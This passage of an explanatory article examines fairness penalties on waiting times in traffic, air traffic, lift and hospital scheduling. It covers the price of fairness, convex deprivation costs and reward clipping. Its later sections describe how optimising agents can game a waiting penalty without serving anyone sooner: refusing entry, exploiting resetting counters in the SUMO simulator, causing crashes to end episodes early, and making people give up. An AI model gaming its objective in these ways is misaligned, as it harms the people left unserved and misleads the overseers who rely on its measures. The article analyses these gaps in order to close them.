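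Economists and engineers often express the loss as a share of the total. According to *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced this measure in 2011 under the name "price of fairness". It applies to goods such as data rates, where more is better:

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ highest possible total.

They also derived upper limits on it. With n users, the price is at most

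1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min.

These limits require every user to have the same maximum, which is the most a user could get if the system served nobody else. They also require that any mixture of two possible results be possible, which a controller can often arrange by alternating between the two.

| Number of users | Limit under proportional fairness | Limit under max-min |
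|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Suppose each link carries 10 megabits per second in the earlier network, where user A needs one data link, C needs another and B needs both. Any of the three could have 10 if the others had nothing. The highest total is 20, with 10 each for A and C and nothing for B. Max-min gives everyone 5, for a total of 15. That is 25% below the highest total, exactly the max-min limit for three users. Proportional fairness gives A and C 6.67 each and B 3.33, for a total of 16.67. That is 16.7% below the highest total, slightly under the limit for proportional fairness.

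The two phones in the previous section had unequal maximums of 10 megabits per second and 1. Max-min fairness lowered their total from 10 to 1.8, a loss of 82%, and proportional fairness lowered it to 5.5, a loss of 45%. Both losses are far above the limits for two users with equal maximums. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) also works out the exact limits for unequal maximums.

The limits are worst cases, and they don't carry over to waits, because a total wait can start near zero. In the earlier example with 1,001 drivers, max-min ranked 599 seconds for everyone above 600 seconds for one driver, which multiplies the total wait by about a thousand. A designer could count the time each person saves compared with some reference wait, but then the percentage lost depends on the reference. The even plan's loss is 6% against a reference of 21 minutes and 1% against 100 minutes,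 although everyone's wait is the same in both cases.

The loss in overall performance varied widely across the experiments described earlier. Squaring the waits caused no loss in Brand and Nikovski's lift scheduler, whereas training on Gini welfare cut the total crop harvest by 31%.

### Does each minute hurt more than the last?

One reason to accept this trade-off is that long waits may do more harm per minute. If so, a steep penalty measures the harm correctly rather than making a concession to fairness, and the sum of waiting times was the wrong total to minimise.

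Researchers who plan disaster relief have developed this idea furthest. In *On the Appropriate Objective Function for Post-Disaster Humanitarian Logistics Models*, Holguín-Veras, Pérez and colleagues (2013) define deprivation cost as the economic value of the suffering caused by lacking a good or service. They argue that relief planners should minimise social cost, which is deprivation cost plus transport and other logistics costs. Their stated aim is the greatest good for the greatest number, so their reasoning is utilitarian even where deprivation cost is nonlinear. In *Inventory-Allocation Distribution Models for Postdisaster Humanitarian Logistics*, Pérez-Rodríguez and Holguín-Veras (2016) build mathematical models for distributing critical supplies on this basis.

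*Discrete choice approach for assessing deprivation cost* (2018) gives some evidence about the shape of the curve. It reports a stated-choice survey of people living in areas of Colombia affected by floods and earthquakes. Such surveys infer how much people value something from their choices between hypothetical options. The estimated costs always rose with the time spent without supplies, and they rose faster as that time grew, so they were convex.

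These answers to hypothetical questions about basic supplies are little guide to the cost of a few minutes at a red light. The cost may also differ between people, so the researchers included socioeconomic characteristics in their models. If poorer people choose cheaper options because they have less to spend, a formula that uses their choices to put a monetary value on suffering could undervalue theirs.

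Convexity also doesn't determine how steep the curve is, since w^1.1 and w³ are both convex. *Deprivation Cost Function Analysis Through Disaster Relief Supply Model* compares seven deprivation cost functions from earlier research, so a relief planner still has to pick one.

Harm from waiting need not be convex everywhere. For a traveller whose train leaves in ten minutes and who can catch the next one half an hour later, the first nine minutes of queueing do little harm, the tenth does a great deal, and the next 20 do almost none because the train has already gone. If many travellers' trains are spread evenly over the half hour, each extra minute of waiting makes about the same number of them miss one. Their average harm is then close to a straight line, even though each traveller's harm rises in steps.

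Once the traveller has missed the train, it is reasonable to serve someone else first. The lift controller that neglects a passenger after 60 seconds behaves similarly, but its passenger still suffers from each further second, even though the penalty has stopped rising.

### When every minute hurts the same

Suppose instead that harm is exactly proportional to the wait, as with lost wages. Harm then gives no reason for a convex penalty, and α should be zero. Someone who gives priority to the worst off can still object to the concentrated plan, because D bears the entire burden. For that person, the steepness of the penalty represents how much priority D should get, which a survey of suffering can't measure.

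The two reasons can also combine. If harm grows as w^1.5 and the designer squares each person's harm to give priority to the worst off, the penalty on waits becomes w³. A designer who has already measured a convex harm function still has to decide whether to make the penalty steeper for the sake of fairness.

*Dynamics of Deprivation Cost in Last Mile Distribution* combines the two differently, by minimising the largest deprivation cost of any delivery. If every recipient has the same cost function, this amounts to minimising the longest deprivation, because whoever waits longest also has the highest cost. The shape of the curve therefore matters only when the functions differ, for instance if one village lacks water and another lacks blankets.

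Fairness and the extra harm of long waits can justify different penalties. Suppose a commuter could wait five minutes on each of four working days, or 20 minutes on Monday and none on the other three. The sum of squared waits is 100 in the first case and 400 in the second. If long waits hurt more per minute, the higher penalty reflects a real difference in harm. If every minute hurts the same, the commuter is equally well off either way, and there is no unfairness to correct because nobody else is involved. Fairness alone would support a convex penalty on each person's total wait over the week or year. But a traffic light can't usually recognise returning drivers, so a designer who cares only about fairness may have to penalise single waits as a rough substitute.

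### Spreading delays between flights

Air traffic planners have used a much gentler curve than the square. When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that controllers can handle, some flights have to wait on the ground, slow down, circle or take another route. In Bertsimas, Lulli and Odoni's *An Integer Optimization Approach to Large-Scale Air Traffic Flow Management* (2011), a computer program chooses among these options for thousands of flights at once. It minimises the sum over all flights of

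(airborne delay)^(1+ε₂) + (ground delay)^(1+ε₁),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small positive numbers and ε₂ is larger, because a delay in the air costs more than one on the ground. Delay comes in periods of 15 minutes in the regional tests.

With an exponent of 1.1, a ground delay of four periods for one flight has a penalty of 4^1.1, or about 4.59, while delays of one period for each of four flights have a total penalty of 4. The program would therefore allow about 15% more total delay to avoid giving it all to one flight. With an exponent of 2, it would allow four times as much total delay. Even an exponent of 1.1 can change which plan is chosen. Among the three plans for four people, the mixed plan then has the lowest penalty, at 26.4 compared with 27.0 for the concentrated plan. With an exponent of 1.05, the concentrated plan still has the lowest penalty.

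The formula has a gap, because it treats the two kinds of delay separately. One flight with a period of ground delay and a period of airborne delay costs 1 + 1 = 2. Two flights with one period each, one on the ground and one in the air, also cost 2. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore apply the larger exponent to each flight's total delay and subtract a discount for the part spent on the ground:

(total delay)^(1+ε₂) − [(ground delay)^(1+ε₂) − (ground delay)^(1+ε₁)].

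The penalty for the single flight is now 2^(1+ε₂), which is more than 2, while the penalties for the two flights still total 2, so the program spreads the delay across two flights.

The penalty's curve doesn't make the calculation much harder. The program works out the penalty for each flight's possible departure and arrival times in advance, so it only has to add up fixed numbers when it compares plans. In simulated problems with 30 airports and 6,475 flights, it took about 12 minutes on average to find a plan within 1% of the best possible score.

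On one simulated problem, the curved objective distributed delay among the delayed flights much more evenly than a weighted linear sum of ground and airborne delay did. That is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the researchers did not examine whether the delays were fair between airlines. An airline could have no badly delayed flight and still have a moderate delay on nearly all of its flights.

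US airlines have agreed on a simpler rule for a single congested airport, where flights land in their originally scheduled order, much like first-come-first-served. No equivalent agreement existed for a whole network when the paper appeared, and Lulli and Odoni (2007) had found in *The European air traffic flow management problem* that efficiency and equity can conflict fundamentally across a network. A plan with the lowest total cost may repeatedly disadvantage certain groups of flights.

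### Units, rare long waits and clipping

A designer who has chosen the right steepness can still program the wrong penalty by recording waits in different units. In w + αw², the squared part equals the linear part at a wait of 1/α, so with α = 0.1 the two are equal at ten minutes if the program records waits in minutes, but at ten seconds if it records them in seconds. The mixed plan has the lowest penalty when waits are in minutes. Switching to seconds with the same α makes the even plan lowest, at 53,280, compared with 54,600 for the mixed plan and 145,200 for the concentrated one. Anyone who copies α = 2 from Raeis and Leon-Garcia's traffic light therefore also needs to copy the length of its time step.

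A single power such as w² avoids this problem because changing the unit multiplies every plan's score by the same number. Mixing two powers reintroduces it. Suppose the air-traffic exponents were 1.2 for airborne delay and 1.1 for ground delay. If delay were measured in minutes, the penalty for 15 minutes in the air would be 31% higher than for 15 minutes on the ground. In periods of 15 minutes, both penalties would be 1. In hours, the airborne penalty would be 13% lower, the opposite of what the designers wanted.

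Steep penalties also make learning noisier. If a thousand drivers wait 30 seconds each, their squared waits add up to 900,000. One more driver who waits 1,000 seconds adds 1,000,000, which is more than half of the new total. With cubes, that driver's share is 97%. If an agent meets such a driver in one episode and not in the next, its penalty more than halves, even if its decisions were equally good.

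For independent, exponentially distributed waits, estimating the average squared wait to a given percentage accuracy takes five times as many samples as estimating the plain average, and estimating the average cubed wait takes 19 times as many. Real waits depend on one another, so the figures would differ, but a steeper penalty will generally need more training.

Large penalties can make neural network training unstable, so programmers often clip the reward, replacing any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Clipping removes the convexity that the designer wanted. If the limit applies to each car's penalty per step, then once a car reaches it, every further step of waiting adds the same amount, as under the linear sum.

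Clipping can bring starvation back. At α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the side-road driver got a green light after 55 seconds, when the charge for one more second reached 2.08, the amount the agent saved by postponing the change. If the program clips each car's charge at 2, the charge never reaches 2.08 and the driver waits forever. The main-road drivers' charges stay below 1.4, so clipping does not affect them. A limit of 2.5 would have left the 55-second wait unchanged.

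Clipping the total penalty for the whole junction does more harm. At α = 2, a car's first three steps of waiting add penalties of 3, 7 and 11. If the limit is 10 per step, one car reaches it by itself on its third step. While that car keeps waiting, the penalty stays at 10 per step however many other cars queue.

Dividing every penalty by the same constant is safer. It keeps the numbers small without changing which policy is best, although one very long wait still makes up the same share of the total.

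## How can an optimiser lower the penalty without serving anyone sooner?

A penalty on waiting depends on a record of who is waiting and for how long, so an optimiser can lower the penalty by leaving people out of the record. For example, a controller that turns away half of all arrivals halves the average queue length, by Little's law, even if everyone it admits waits as long as before.

Refused demand means the people a system turns away, keeps outside or drops from the count. A learning agent can create it without intending to, because training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty. In one case, an automated car learned to stop on a ramp because doing so raised average speed.

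### Refusal pays sooner under a steep penalty

Suppose that refusing someone adds a fixed amount R to the penalty. A person who would wait w adds f(w) if the controller admits them and R if it refuses them. An agent that can predict the wait picks whichever is lower, so it faces

effective penalty = the smaller of f(w) and R.

The table compares a linear penalty with w + 0.01w² when R is 100.

| Wait, w | Linear penalty | Saved by refusing | w + 0.01w² | Saved by refusing |
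|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 144 | 44 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 600 | 500 |
| 400 | 400 | 300 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

Refusing someone lowers the total penalty if their wait would exceed 100 under the linear penalty, or about 62 under the convex one. Beyond that point the effective penalty stops rising with the wait, just like a penalty that counts the number of waits over 60 seconds. The designer made the penalty steep to protect people with long waits, but the steepness no longer applies to them.

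A convex penalty can also lead an agent to refuse one person rather than have two people wait a moderate time. Suppose the agent can either have two people wait 45 minutes each, or refuse one, for a fixed penalty of 100, and serve the other immediately. If the penalty for waiting is the sum of the waiting times, the two waits add up to 90, so the agent serves both people. If the penalty for a wait of w minutes is w + 0.01w², the two waits add up to 130.5, so the agent refuses one person.

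Removing someone who is already waiting avoids only the penalty they have yet to accrue. If a person has ten minutes left to wait, removing them avoids 10 units under the linear penalty, however long they have already waited. Under w + 0.01w², it avoids 11 units for a new arrival, 31 for someone who has waited 100 minutes and 71 for someone who has waited 300. If removal carries its own penalty of 50, the agent keeps the new arrival and removes the person who has waited 300 minutes.

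Dropping someone can improve the other objectives too. If four people wait 4, 4, 4 and 10 minutes, dropping the last person cuts the longest wait to 4 minutes. Under proportional fairness, a phone that receives 0.005 megabits per second contributes log 0.005, or about −5.3, to the sum of logarithms, so deleting the phone raises the sum.

### Which routes have people documented?

An optimiser could lower the penalty without serving anyone sooner in at least five ways. For some of them, the evidence shows that the gap in the record exists, but not that an agent has learned to exploit it.

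| Route | What the penalty leaves out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing entry | The refused person's whole wait | SUMO, the traffic simulator, has a setting that discards cars |
| Resetting the clock | The wait before the reset | One of SUMO's counters resets, and hospital staff have described stopped clocks |
| Charging only on completion | Everyone who never gets served | Common in traffic measures |
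| Ending the episode early | All later waiting | Possible in principle |
| Making people give up | The wait they would still have had | Long waits do make patients leave, but that does not show that anyone used this to lower a measure |

The last route can lower a squared penalty even when the controller counts every minute of waiting correctly. Suppose caller A has waited 18 minutes and will hang up at 20, while caller B has just rung. Each call takes ten minutes. Answering A first gives waits of 18 and 10 minutes, for a penalty of 18² + 10² = 424. Answering B first makes A hang up, for a penalty of 20² = 400, so the agent answers B. If A were willing to hold, answering B first would give a penalty of 28² = 784, and the agent would answer A first.

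When every reward is negative, an agent can lower its total penalty by ending the episode early. Suppose clearing a junction will add 250 units to the penalty for waiting, while a crash adds 200 units and ends the episode. The agent gets a lower penalty by causing the crash. A steeper waiting penalty raises the 250 and leaves the 200 unchanged, so it strengthens the incentive to crash. A traffic light can't end the episode early if the simulation runs for a fixed time, but a program that drives cars may be able to.

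### Which waits does SUMO count?

Several of the traffic studies described earlier used SUMO, which offers more than one measure of waiting. The choice of measure determines what an agent can ignore.

SUMO's basic waiting-time counter adds up the time a car spends below 0.1 metres per second and, according to the documentation, returns to zero when the car goes faster. A car in a long queue may move up several times before it crosses, and each move erases the wait so far. A reply in the sumo-user mailing list thread *How to calculate the sojourn time of à vehicle on a lane* (2022) therefore advises users to keep their own record of the wait when a car waits through more than one cycle of the light.

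If a car's waiting-time counter resets whenever the car moves, an agent penalised on the squares of these counters would gain by making queues shuffle forward. Suppose ten cars have each stood for 60 seconds. A short green light lets two of them cross, and the other eight roll forward a few metres and stop again. The sum of the counters falls from 600 to zero, and the sum of their squares from 36,000 to zero, although eight drivers are still waiting. A driver who goes through four such cycles waits 240 seconds, whose square is 57,600, but the four separate waits of 60 seconds add only 14,400 to the penalty.

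*Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) defines a vehicle's delay as the time since it last moved faster than 0.1 metres per second. But it also describes averaging the delay vehicles have accumulated since entering the network, which differs for any car that stops more than once.

SUMO's other counter, accumulated waiting time, does not reset when a car moves. But by default it covers only the last 100 seconds, as a developer explains in *WaintingTime* (2020) on the sumo-user mailing list. A car that has stood for ten minutes then has the same accumulated wait as one that has stood for 100 seconds.

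Like clipping, this 100-second limit stops the penalty from escalating as a car keeps waiting. If each car's accumulated wait is added to the penalty every second, a ten-minute wait should add 1 + 2 + … + 600 = 180,300 units. With the limit, the amount added each second stops rising after 100 seconds, and the total is 55,050.

SUMO also moves stuck cars. If a car stands at the front of a queue for more than 300 seconds, SUMO treats the traffic as gridlocked and teleports the car to the next free road on its route. If there is no room, the car travels along its route outside the network until there is space or the route ends. An optional setting removes such cars altogether.

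The side-road driver who never gets a green light would therefore leave the queue after about five minutes under the default settings. A researcher looking for starvation might find none, because the simulator had removed the stuck cars from the queue. SUMO reports the number of teleported cars, so a reader can check for this if the researchers publish the figure.

### Cars that never enter the map

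When an entry road is full, the traffic simulator SUMO places new cars in an insertion queue outside the network and keeps trying to add them. It records their time in this queue separately, as departure delay. An optional setting makes it discard any car that has been unable to enter for a given time.

Suppose an entry road is 200 metres long and each stopped car takes up 7.5 metres. The road then holds 26 cars. If 100 cars are queuing for it, 74 wait outside the map, and the queue-length penalty is 26 per step. It would still be 26 if 500 cars were waiting outside. Once a road is full, a longer queue does not increase the agent's penalty, so the agent has less reason to serve that road than one where the whole queue is visible.

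SUMO's own measure of delay, time loss, has this gap. When Radi (2022), in *Regarding vehicle delay in the virtual queues*, asked what it covers, the SUMO developer Jakob Erdmann replied that it counts only the time lost after a car has entered the network. He suggested adding the departure delay. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses time loss as its measure of delay, and its agent is penalised for the delay of each vehicle on the roads approaching the junction. As described, this reward leaves out cars that have yet to enter.

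Many evaluations also leave out cars that have not finished their trips. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) measures travel time from a car's actual entry to its arrival, and the simulator records it only on arrival. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) likewise defines average travel time and average delay over completed trips. If 90 cars finish in two minutes each and ten are still stuck after an hour, the average for completed trips is two minutes. Including the hour that each of the ten has already spent raises the average to 7.8 minutes.

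SUMO's documentation warns that two simulations stopped at the same time may differ in how many cars have entered and arrived. For a fair comparison, it recommends adding up travel time and departure delay for every car in the input, including those still waiting to enter or still travelling.

Other software changes the defaults. SUMO-RL's *Sumo Environment*, which connects the simulator to learning agents, closes some of these gaps:

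| Setting | SUMO | SUMO-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered by accumulated waiting | 100 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| Teleporting a stuck car | After 300 seconds | Never |
| Discarding cars that cannot enter | Only if the user asks for it | Only if the user asks for it |

SUMO-RL's *Reward* explains that the default reward is the fall in the total waiting time of approaching vehicles. OpenEnv, a collection of environments for training agents, has the same default. When a car leaves the count, the reward rises by the same amount whether the car has crossed the junction or the simulator has removed it. Once a car has stood for longer than the memory limit, further waiting adds nothing to the total and so isn't penalised.

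### Paying only when someone is served

Traffic researchers can measure waits carefully and still train an agent with a reward that omits some of them. *Courteous Behavior of Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections via Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that controls a junction without traffic lights. The agent tells some automated cars to stop so that drivers on lower-priority roads can go.

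Their measure of travel time closes two of the gaps above. It starts when a car is due to appear in the simulator, even if a jam keeps the car out, and for cars still waiting at the end it runs until the episode stops. But the agent's reward comes only when a car gets through. For a car with travel time T, it is

aT + b,

where a and b are constants. A car that never gets through adds nothing, instead of a penalty.

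The reward also rises with travel time. Yan and colleagues intended this to help a driver stuck beside a stream of priority traffic, since releasing that driver brings a larger reward than releasing one of the others. With the wrong constants, this design would also encourage delay. At γ = 0.99 per second, holding a car for one more second raises its reward by *a* but discounts the whole reward by 1%. Delay increases the discounted reward while *T* is less than 99 − *b*/*a*. With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2, the agent would maximise its reward by holding each car until its travel time reached 79 seconds. With *b* = 1, it would never gain by waiting.

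Yan and colleagues chose their constants partly to favour releasing every car as soon as possible. Their results show improved traffic flow, so any incentive to delay cars does not seem to have dominated. Applying a penalty at each step would avoid any such incentive, because a car would add more to the total penalty the longer it stayed.

### The Amsterdam ring road

*C-EQ-ALINEA*, a ramp-metering study from January 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell shorter waits from fewer people. It tests a new controller in a simulation of Amsterdam's A10, a 32-kilometre ring road with 20 entry ramps. The controller builds on ALINEA, a widely used rule that releases fewer cars from a ramp when the motorway beyond it gets too full. The new controller also moves each ramp's release rate towards those of its neighbours, which spreads the waiting.

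The researchers ran ten simulations of each controller in SUMO and evaluated the period from 10 am to 6 pm. In the table, METALINE is an older method that coordinates several ramps. The last two columns show the new controller when each ramp takes account of one or three ramps on either side.

| | No metering | ALINEA | METALINE | New, one ramp | New, three ramps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles that entered | 44,994 | 44,812 | 43,555 | 43,749 | 40,798 |
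| Total delay (hours) | 3,591 | 2,230 | 2,079 | 1,936 | 1,479 |
| Gini index of delay across ramps | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Average delay at the worst ramp (seconds) | 550 | 330 | 325 | 272 | 259 |

The strongest setting cut total delay by 59% compared with no metering, and delays became more equal across ramps. But 4,196 fewer vehicles entered, a drop of 9.3%. The researchers point out that the counts stayed above 40,000 and read this as "robust throughput preservation". They also report an arrival rate of 99.7%, but this is arrivals divided by the number of vehicles that entered, so vehicles that fail to enter do not lower it.

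If the missing vehicles were in SUMO's outside queue, their drivers were waiting too, but the paper does not state whether total delay includes that time. In each column of its results, total delay equals total travel time minus the time the same distance would take at about 101 kilometres per hour. SUMO measures travel time from when a vehicle enters the network, so total delay leaves out the outside queue unless the researchers added that wait to travel time themselves.

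Omitting time spent waiting outside could change the comparison. The strongest setting saved 751 hours of delay relative to ordinary ALINEA, but 4,014 fewer vehicles entered. An average wait outside of just over 11 minutes for those vehicles would cancel the saving. Relative to no metering, it would take an average of about 30 minutes. Vehicles that did enter may also have waited outside first, which would lower both figures.

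Full ramps are one plausible explanation for the missing cars. In SUMO, a ramp that is full back to the edge of the map keeps later cars out. The researchers' method assumes enough room on the ramps, which many real ramps lack, and they list this as a limitation. Some of the missing cars may also have entered after 6 pm.

The controller follows a fixed formula and does not learn, and the researchers tuned it to maximise throughput, not to minimise delay, so this is not evidence of gaming. The milder setting did not reduce traffic by much. It let in more vehicles than METALINE, and total delay was lower. It is unclear how much of the additional improvement in the strongest setting came from better control and how much from fewer cars on the road.

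*sumoITScontrol* (Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis, 2026), a paper from a few months later by three of the study's four authors, warns of the general problem that SUMO can insert significantly fewer vehicles than a researcher specifies. It recommends measuring the actual flow with detectors or through SUMO's programming interface.

### When hospitals manage the list

Human organisations held accountable for waiting times can use the same methods. From 2001 to 2005, the English health service gave each hospital trust a public rating of zero to three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). In a longer article, *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that such a system assumes that a measured part can stand for the whole service and that problems of measurement and gaming do not matter. They test both assumptions against evidence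 from English health care.

According to a summary in *Performance targets*, family doctors had a target to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices responded in 2005 by no longer booking appointments more than two or three days ahead. A patient who wanted to book for the following week had to ring again later, and the recorded wait started from that call. The practice could therefore meet the target without seeing the patient any sooner.

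Stopping the clock early has the same effect. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* reports interviews at a hospital where staff spoke of patients "falling off the screen". Ward staff described patients who disappeared from the emergency department's display before reaching the ward. The hospital had also made real changes, including a discharge ward and a new unit to manage operations, so an improvement in its recorded waits could reflect both faster care and clocks stopped too early.

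In May 2014, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs reported that about 1,700 veterans were waiting for a primary-care appointment at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, without appearing on the official electronic list, so their waits were not being timed. Investigators also checked the records of 226 veterans. The hospital's data showed an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but the investigators found that these veterans had waited an average of 115 days.

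The penalty can also fall when patients leave without being treated. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* lists leaving before seeing a clinician among the known effects of long waits. If a hospital measures only the waits of patients it treats, these departures would remove some of the longest waits from its figures without staff altering any records.

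Hospitals have legitimate reasons to remove names from waiting lists, such as duplicate entries and patients who have recovered or gone elsewhere. But even correct removals make the length of a list hard to interpret. If 100 people join a list, 90 receive treatment and 30 leave for other reasons, the list shrinks by 20 even though the hospital treated fewer people than joined.

Hospitals have also met targets by questionable means that did not involve hidden demand. In 2000, the English government set out to reduce the maximum wait for hospital admission from about 18 months to six by the end of 2005. Waits began to fall, but *Space, place and (waiting) time* cites research that found little increase in hospital activity, because hospitals were taking the patients who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs. Those patients were treated sooner, but people whose needs the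 target did not measure were worse off, as can happen under any max-min objective.

### Starting the clock at the request

A designer can count each wait from when a person asks for service, not from when the system lets them in. In a simulation, this is the scheduled entry time, as in Yan and colleagues' measure. At a hospital, it is the date of the first request, and counting from that date would have added the 1,700 veterans in Phoenix to the list.

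At a real junction, the controller usually has no record of a car until a detector registers it. Raeis and Leon-Garcia measure each car's wait from when it stops for the red light, so time in slow traffic further back does not count. A detector further up the road would allow measurement to start earlier, but a long enough queue will extend past that detector too.

Starting the clock earlier also doesn't help if the request is never recorded. If a practice refuses to write down a patient's request for an appointment next week, the wait has no start date. Someone can also reset the clock by cancelling a request and entering a new one, unless the record links the two.

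### Pricing refusals

An agent has no reason to refuse anyone if a refusal adds more to the penalty than any wait could. The amount added for a refusal, R, must then exceed f(w) at the longest plausible wait. If that wait is 300 minutes, R must be more than 300 units under the linear penalty, 1,200 under w + 0.01w² and 90,000 under w². R must also apply whenever someone leaves unserved, including when they give up. In the example with the two callers, adding 25 units for the caller who hangs up would be enough to make the agent answer A first.

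The penalty for refusing someone fails if their wait turns out longer than the designer thought plausible, because refusal then again adds less to the total than the wait does. A very high refusal penalty causes the opposite problem. When more people arrive than the system can ever serve, some will have to go without. It may be better to tell them at once, so that they can go elsewhere, than to keep them in a queue for five hours, but an agent penalised 90,000 units for a refusal would keep them in the queue.

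A few large penalties also make training noisier, as a few very long waits do. Some people leave for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as recovering before they are treated. Penalising these departures holds the agent responsible for events it cannot affect, but exempting them lets whoever assigns the reasons hide refusals. Most importantly, the penalty applies only to recorded refusals.

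### Charging for people left at the end

The penalty can include people still waiting when an episode ends. Counting their waits so far removes the advantage of never serving them, but it still understates long waits. If someone has waited 60 seconds when the episode ends and would have waited 300, the squared penalty is 3,600 instead of 90,000. A steeper penalty makes this gap larger.

Running the simulation until everyone has left gives the actual waits. But if no new cars arrive during this extra time, the remaining cars get through faster than on a normal day, and an agent could learn to postpone difficult cases until then. Decima's training used random end times, which make it harder to plan for the end but leave the last waits incomplete.

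None of these charges applies to someone who dropped out before the end of the episode. For example, a car that SUMO discarded halfway through is not in the final queue.

### Counting arrivals independently

The most general check compares the number of people who asked for service with what happened to them:

requests = served + still waiting + refused + gave up.

The count of requests should come from a source that the controller cannot affect. If 1,000 people asked, and the records show 900 served, 40 still waiting and 20 refused or gone, then 40 people are missing from the records. SUMO's statistics allow a similar check because they list the vehicles it inserted and those still waiting to enter. Publishing the number still outside at 6 pm and the total departure delay would settle most of the uncertainty about the Amsterdam study.

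The balance shows that people are missing, but not how long they waited or why they left. It also can't show that a waiting clock has reset, because it only counts people. When the eight drivers roll forward and stop again, their clocks reset, but the total still includes all eight.

The penalty also omits people who have given up on the service. Suppose 1,000 drivers use a ramp every morning, and after a month of long waits 50 of them switch to a slower route through town. A detector at the ramp now counts 950 arrivals and 950 departures. The waits on the ramp are shorter, and the penalty omits the 50 drivers' extra travel time. In a simulation, researchers can prevent this by giving every controller the same list of trips and timing each trip from its scheduled start. On a real road, they would need a survey or traffic counts on the other routes.
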